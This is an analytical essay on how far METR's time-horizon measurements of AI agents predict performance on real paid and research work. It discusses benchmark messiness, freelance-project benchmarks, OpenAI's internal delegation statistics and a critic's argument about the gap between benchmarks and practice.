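A forecast about 40-hour tasks on TH2 covers only work that METR can describe in writing, give to a stranger and score. Much paid work doesn't meet those conditions, so the forecast could come true while agents still can't do an employee's full week of work.

### A week-long task and a week on the job

Suppose a company wants to move its billing records to a new database. In a benchmark version of this task, the agent gets a copy of the records and a full specification, and a hidden test compares the totals before and after the move. An employee doing the same job has no written specification and has to ask the accounts department which old records still matter, and the answer changes partway through. Customers keep paying during the move, and afterwards two managers may disagree about whether it went well.

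Witkin quotes a list of five such differences from METR's own paper. A program scores every METR task, and no task involves another agent to work with or compete against. Few tasks require the agent to use a limited resource efficiently, and very few punish a single mistake. The environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, adds that tasks at work depend on one another and that people often disagree about whether a task has succeeded.

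An agent that rarely fails can still do more harm than good if its mistakes are serious enough. Suppose an agent saves a company $1,000 whenever it completes a job correctly, but one job in 50 ends in an error that costs $60,000 to repair. The agent succeeds 98% of the time, but the company loses an average of $220 per job. A benchmark would count that error the same as any other failed run.

Automatic scoring also affects which skills agents learn. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning has driven gains in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is vague or slow to appear. Agents may therefore improve fastest at the work that is easiest to put into a benchmark. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar pattern inside AI companies. Agents completed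 software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify, such as rewriting an existing program or making one faster. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating what an adversary would do.

### METR's messiness ratings

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much these differences matter. They rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, limits the agent's resources or takes place in a changing environment. Among tasks that take people equally long, agents did worse on the messier ones.

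They also found that models had improved at similar rates on the more and less messy tasks, with no sign of progress leveling off on the messier ones. If messiness divides every model's time horizon by the same factor, agents will reach a given length of messy task a fixed time after they reach the same length of clean task. For a factor of ten, which is 3.3 doublings, that delay would be about 14 months at 131 days per doubling.

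A program scores every task in the suite, and no task involves another agent, so even the messiest tasks lack two of the main features of ordinary work. Comparing tasks within the suite therefore can't detect the effect of either feature. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress may be meaningfully slower on the tasks an AI would have to do to automate software engineers' jobs.

Witkin emphasizes another result from the same analysis, that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks. He argues that METR should have made this its main finding because these tasks are the closest to real work. He is right that they are a better starting point for anyone interested in jobs. But 30% is an average over tasks that range in length from a minute upward, so it doesn't contradict a 50% horizon of an hour or two. If the messier tasks are also longer, their length explains part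 of the low score. The figure also comes from models released by early 2025, when the best horizon was under two hours.

The logs of failed runs give some idea of what goes wrong. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1:

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating actions that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
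| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The newer model had mostly stopped repeating itself, but half of its failures came from giving up or submitting too early. The comparison isn't exact, because the tasks o1 failed were harder. The researchers also noticed that agents struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to look for information. An agent moving the billing records would face both problems, since it would have to ask about the old records and might not learn for weeks that it had misunderstood the answer.

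### Time horizons outside software

A time horizon measured on software tasks doesn't transfer to other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons from scores on other benchmarks and finds similar exponential trends in other domains, but the horizons differ in length.

Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, so the method has to work with less data than METR has for its own suite. A single score can't determine both an agent's horizon and the steepness of its success curve, *b*, so the analyst has to get *b* from another source. For example, an agent that scores 70% on a benchmark whose tasks all take people about 30 minutes has a 50% horizon of 80 minutes if *b* is 0.6 and 130 minutes if *b* is 0.4.

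METR checked the method on its own tasks, using only the overall success rates. The resulting horizons were usually within 25% of the originals and always within a factor of two. That is accurate enough to detect a tenfold difference between domains, but not to rank two domains whose horizons differ by 50%. METR also changed how it estimates task length. Where it knew how often people failed a task, it treated a lower human success rate as a sign of greater difficulty. Its first paper had ignored those failures.

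Similar trends in several domains are evidence that the growth isn't specific to METR's tasks. They are weaker evidence about ordinary work, because a benchmark in any field needs tasks with a defined result.

### Paid freelance projects

Some benchmarks make their tasks more realistic by using work that somebody has already paid for. SWE-Lancer has 1,400 freelance software jobs from the website Upwork, which paid over $1 million in total. The Remote Labor Index, released by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI in October 2025, covers many more kinds of work. Its 240 projects include architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

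At launch, the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. The projects had taken the freelancers a median of about 11.5 hours. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's tasks. If *b* is 0.6, an agent with that horizon should pass about 20% of tasks that take 11.5 hours, which is eight times Manus's rate.

Several differences could explain the gap. Many of the projects require an agent to judge images, sound or three-dimensional models, while METR's tasks are mostly code. A client also judges the whole result, as the maintainers did when they rejected about half of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The 2.5% figure is for agents from autumn 2025, so it doesn't indicate what current agents could earn, but it shows how far a horizon measured on software could overstate success at other paid work of the same length.

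### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November 2026 study included some tasks without an automatic grader. Kinniment and colleagues were interested in abilities that matter for automating AI research, and researchers often have to decide whether an idea is good before they can test it.

According to Newsroom America, which summarizes MIT Technology Review, models in one task had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

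According to the summary, METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both results can be true if the bar is for a competent proposal and "useful" means METR would build and run the evaluation. On that interpretation, models have improved a lot in a year but have not yet designed an evaluation METR wants. Reporting only one of the two results would give the wrong impression.

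These ratings also can't produce a trend like the one for time horizons. The labels don't show how large an improvement from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is, or how much further a model must go to be useful. Reviewers' standards can change as they see better proposals. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Philosophical arguments are also hard to score because there is no answer key. If models are scored on how closely they agree with expert readers, a high score means less the more the experts disagree with one another. A model that noticed a flaw the experts had missed would lose points. The result is still informative, since people did better than models on the same task, but it measures whether models judge arguments as people do.

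Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. The two tasks cover only a small part of research judgment, so an agent could do poorly on both and still be good at deciding which experiment to run next, or the reverse.

### OpenAI's figures on its own research

OpenAI's data avoid the problem of artificial tasks because they cover work that its researchers gave to agents. According to OpenAI's November 2026 report, of the tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

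The rates for particular kinds of work cover the period from 1 August to 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The figures below also draw on TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and on a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

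| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar reports that agents did considerably worse at launching training runs than at monitoring them, though the two sound like closely related parts of the same job. An employer who knew only the average would have agents launch too many runs and monitor too few.

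OpenAI measured itself, and it explained in September that an AI system had judged whether each task succeeded and that the task lengths were estimates of how long a person would take. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the success rates in the two reports shouldn't be combined into one series.

Each of these choices could affect the result. An AI judge may accept work that looks finished but isn't, and TechRadar notes that such work can contain mistakes that take a lot of correction. Leaving out uncertain outcomes may remove the messiest tasks, because it is often unclear whether the agent succeeded at those. OpenAI also had a reason to report progress, because it had announced a year earlier that it would have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It did publish the unflattering 25%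 along with the 79%, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks or repeat the grading.

The largest uncertainty about the increase is which tasks researchers chose to delegate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of what researchers delegate, overall success rises from 30% to 47% even though the agents haven't improved. OpenAI's September report found notable growth in monitoring and technical help between January and August, and agents are best at those two kinds of work. But the report also found researchers delegating more complex work, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may have affected the figures. It could separate these changes from improvement in the agents by publishing the March and October rates for each kind of task within each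 length band.

"Without human help" is also a strict standard. In the September data, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that share still held in October, agents with some help would have completed more than 70% of such tasks, compared with the published 35% without help. A task doesn't count as a success if a researcher spends five minutes correcting the agent, even if the agent saves the researcher five hours.

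This helps to explain why OpenAI's researchers value agents that fail more than half of their longer tasks. By mid-October, over two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months rather than lose the agents. The choice was hypothetical, so the answer is only a rough indication. Staff attributed most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to people, though some who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed certain solutions together with an agent.

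### Naam's case against the charts

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that these data refute projections from benchmarks. He compares the lengths of tasks that models complete with 80% success. From OpenAI's data he gets about 16 minutes, after raising the figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. From similar data that Google published with Gemini 4 Argon, he gets about nine minutes. Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's horizons are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

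He also argues that the gap is growing. At 80% success, the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart predicted. This claim is more damaging than the size of the gap, because exponential growth would make up even a constant hundredfold gap (about seven doublings) within a few years.

#### How large is the gap?

Naam's factor of 33 implies a benchmark horizon of nearly nine hours (33 × 16 minutes). That figure comes from a rule of thumb for converting scores on Epoch AI's index into 80% horizons, not from a METR measurement. The latest measured value Naam gives is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, but it is for an earlier model from a different company.

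The two sides may also be basing their estimates on different people's working times. METR's task lengths are the times skilled newcomers need, and on METR's own code newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know its systems, 16 minutes of their time could correspond to between 80 minutes and nearly five hours of a newcomer's, a range that includes the four hours measured for Mythos Preview. Naam allows for a tenfold difference between specialists and general programmers, but says this is too small to close the gap. That is true if the gap is a factor of 33, but a tenfold difference would account for most of a factor of 15.

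Even so, Naam is right about what the gap means for an employer. A manager measures work by how long it takes the people already on the team, so a four-hour horizon on METR's chart is a poor reason to expect an agent to succeed four times out of five on work that takes them half a day.

The 16-minute figure is uncertain too. Neither of OpenAI's published October rates is close to 80%, so estimating the 80% point from them means extending a curve well below two hours. A logistic curve through the two rates, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint, reaches 80% at about 16 minutes with no allowance for impossible tasks. If one task in ten was impossible, the same calculation gives 26 minutes. Naam's adjusted figure is lower than 26 minutes, which suggests that his allowance was smaller or that agents did worse on short tasks than the curve predicts.

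#### Is the gap growing?

The same calculation for March and October gives these horizons:

| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row supports Naam. At that rate, OpenAI's figure would fall further behind a benchmark horizon that doubles every four months. The two series differ much less in the 50% row.

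The rows differ because the curve for October is flatter (*b* falls from 0.69 to 0.46). Agents improved more on the four-to-eight-hour tasks than on the two-to-four-hour ones, and extending the flatter curve down to short tasks makes it look as if agents hardly improved there. If the steepness stayed the same, at 0.58, both horizons would have doubled about every 3.5 months, almost exactly the pace reported for METR's new suite in November. Four rounded percentages aren't enough to tell whether the steepness changed. Results for tasks under two hours would help most, because success rates on those tasks are closest to 80%.

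A flattening curve appears in METR's data as well as OpenAI's. On METR's tasks, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon was about twice as large for Claude Opus 4.6 as for the models in the first paper. Reliability may therefore be improving more slowly than the usual chart of 50% horizons suggests, both on benchmarks and at work. This could explain part of Naam's growing gap.

The data thus contradict a literal reading of the charts, in which agents can reliably do any task whose length matches their horizon. They are consistent with the finding that agents are improving quickly, since success rates also rose in OpenAI's data, nearly tripling in seven months for the longer tasks. METR itself warns against the literal reading. It calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work and expects agents to do worse when people judge their work as a whole.

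OpenAI could settle much of the disagreement with a few dozen of the tasks its researchers have delegated. It could time its own staff and outside contractors on them, have people grade the agents' results, and let METR run the same models on TH2. If the agents' horizon in contractors' hours matched the one on TH2, the difference between Naam's figures and METR's would mostly come from whose time they count. If it was still many times shorter, something about the work itself, such as unclear goals or missing feedback, would have to explain the rest.
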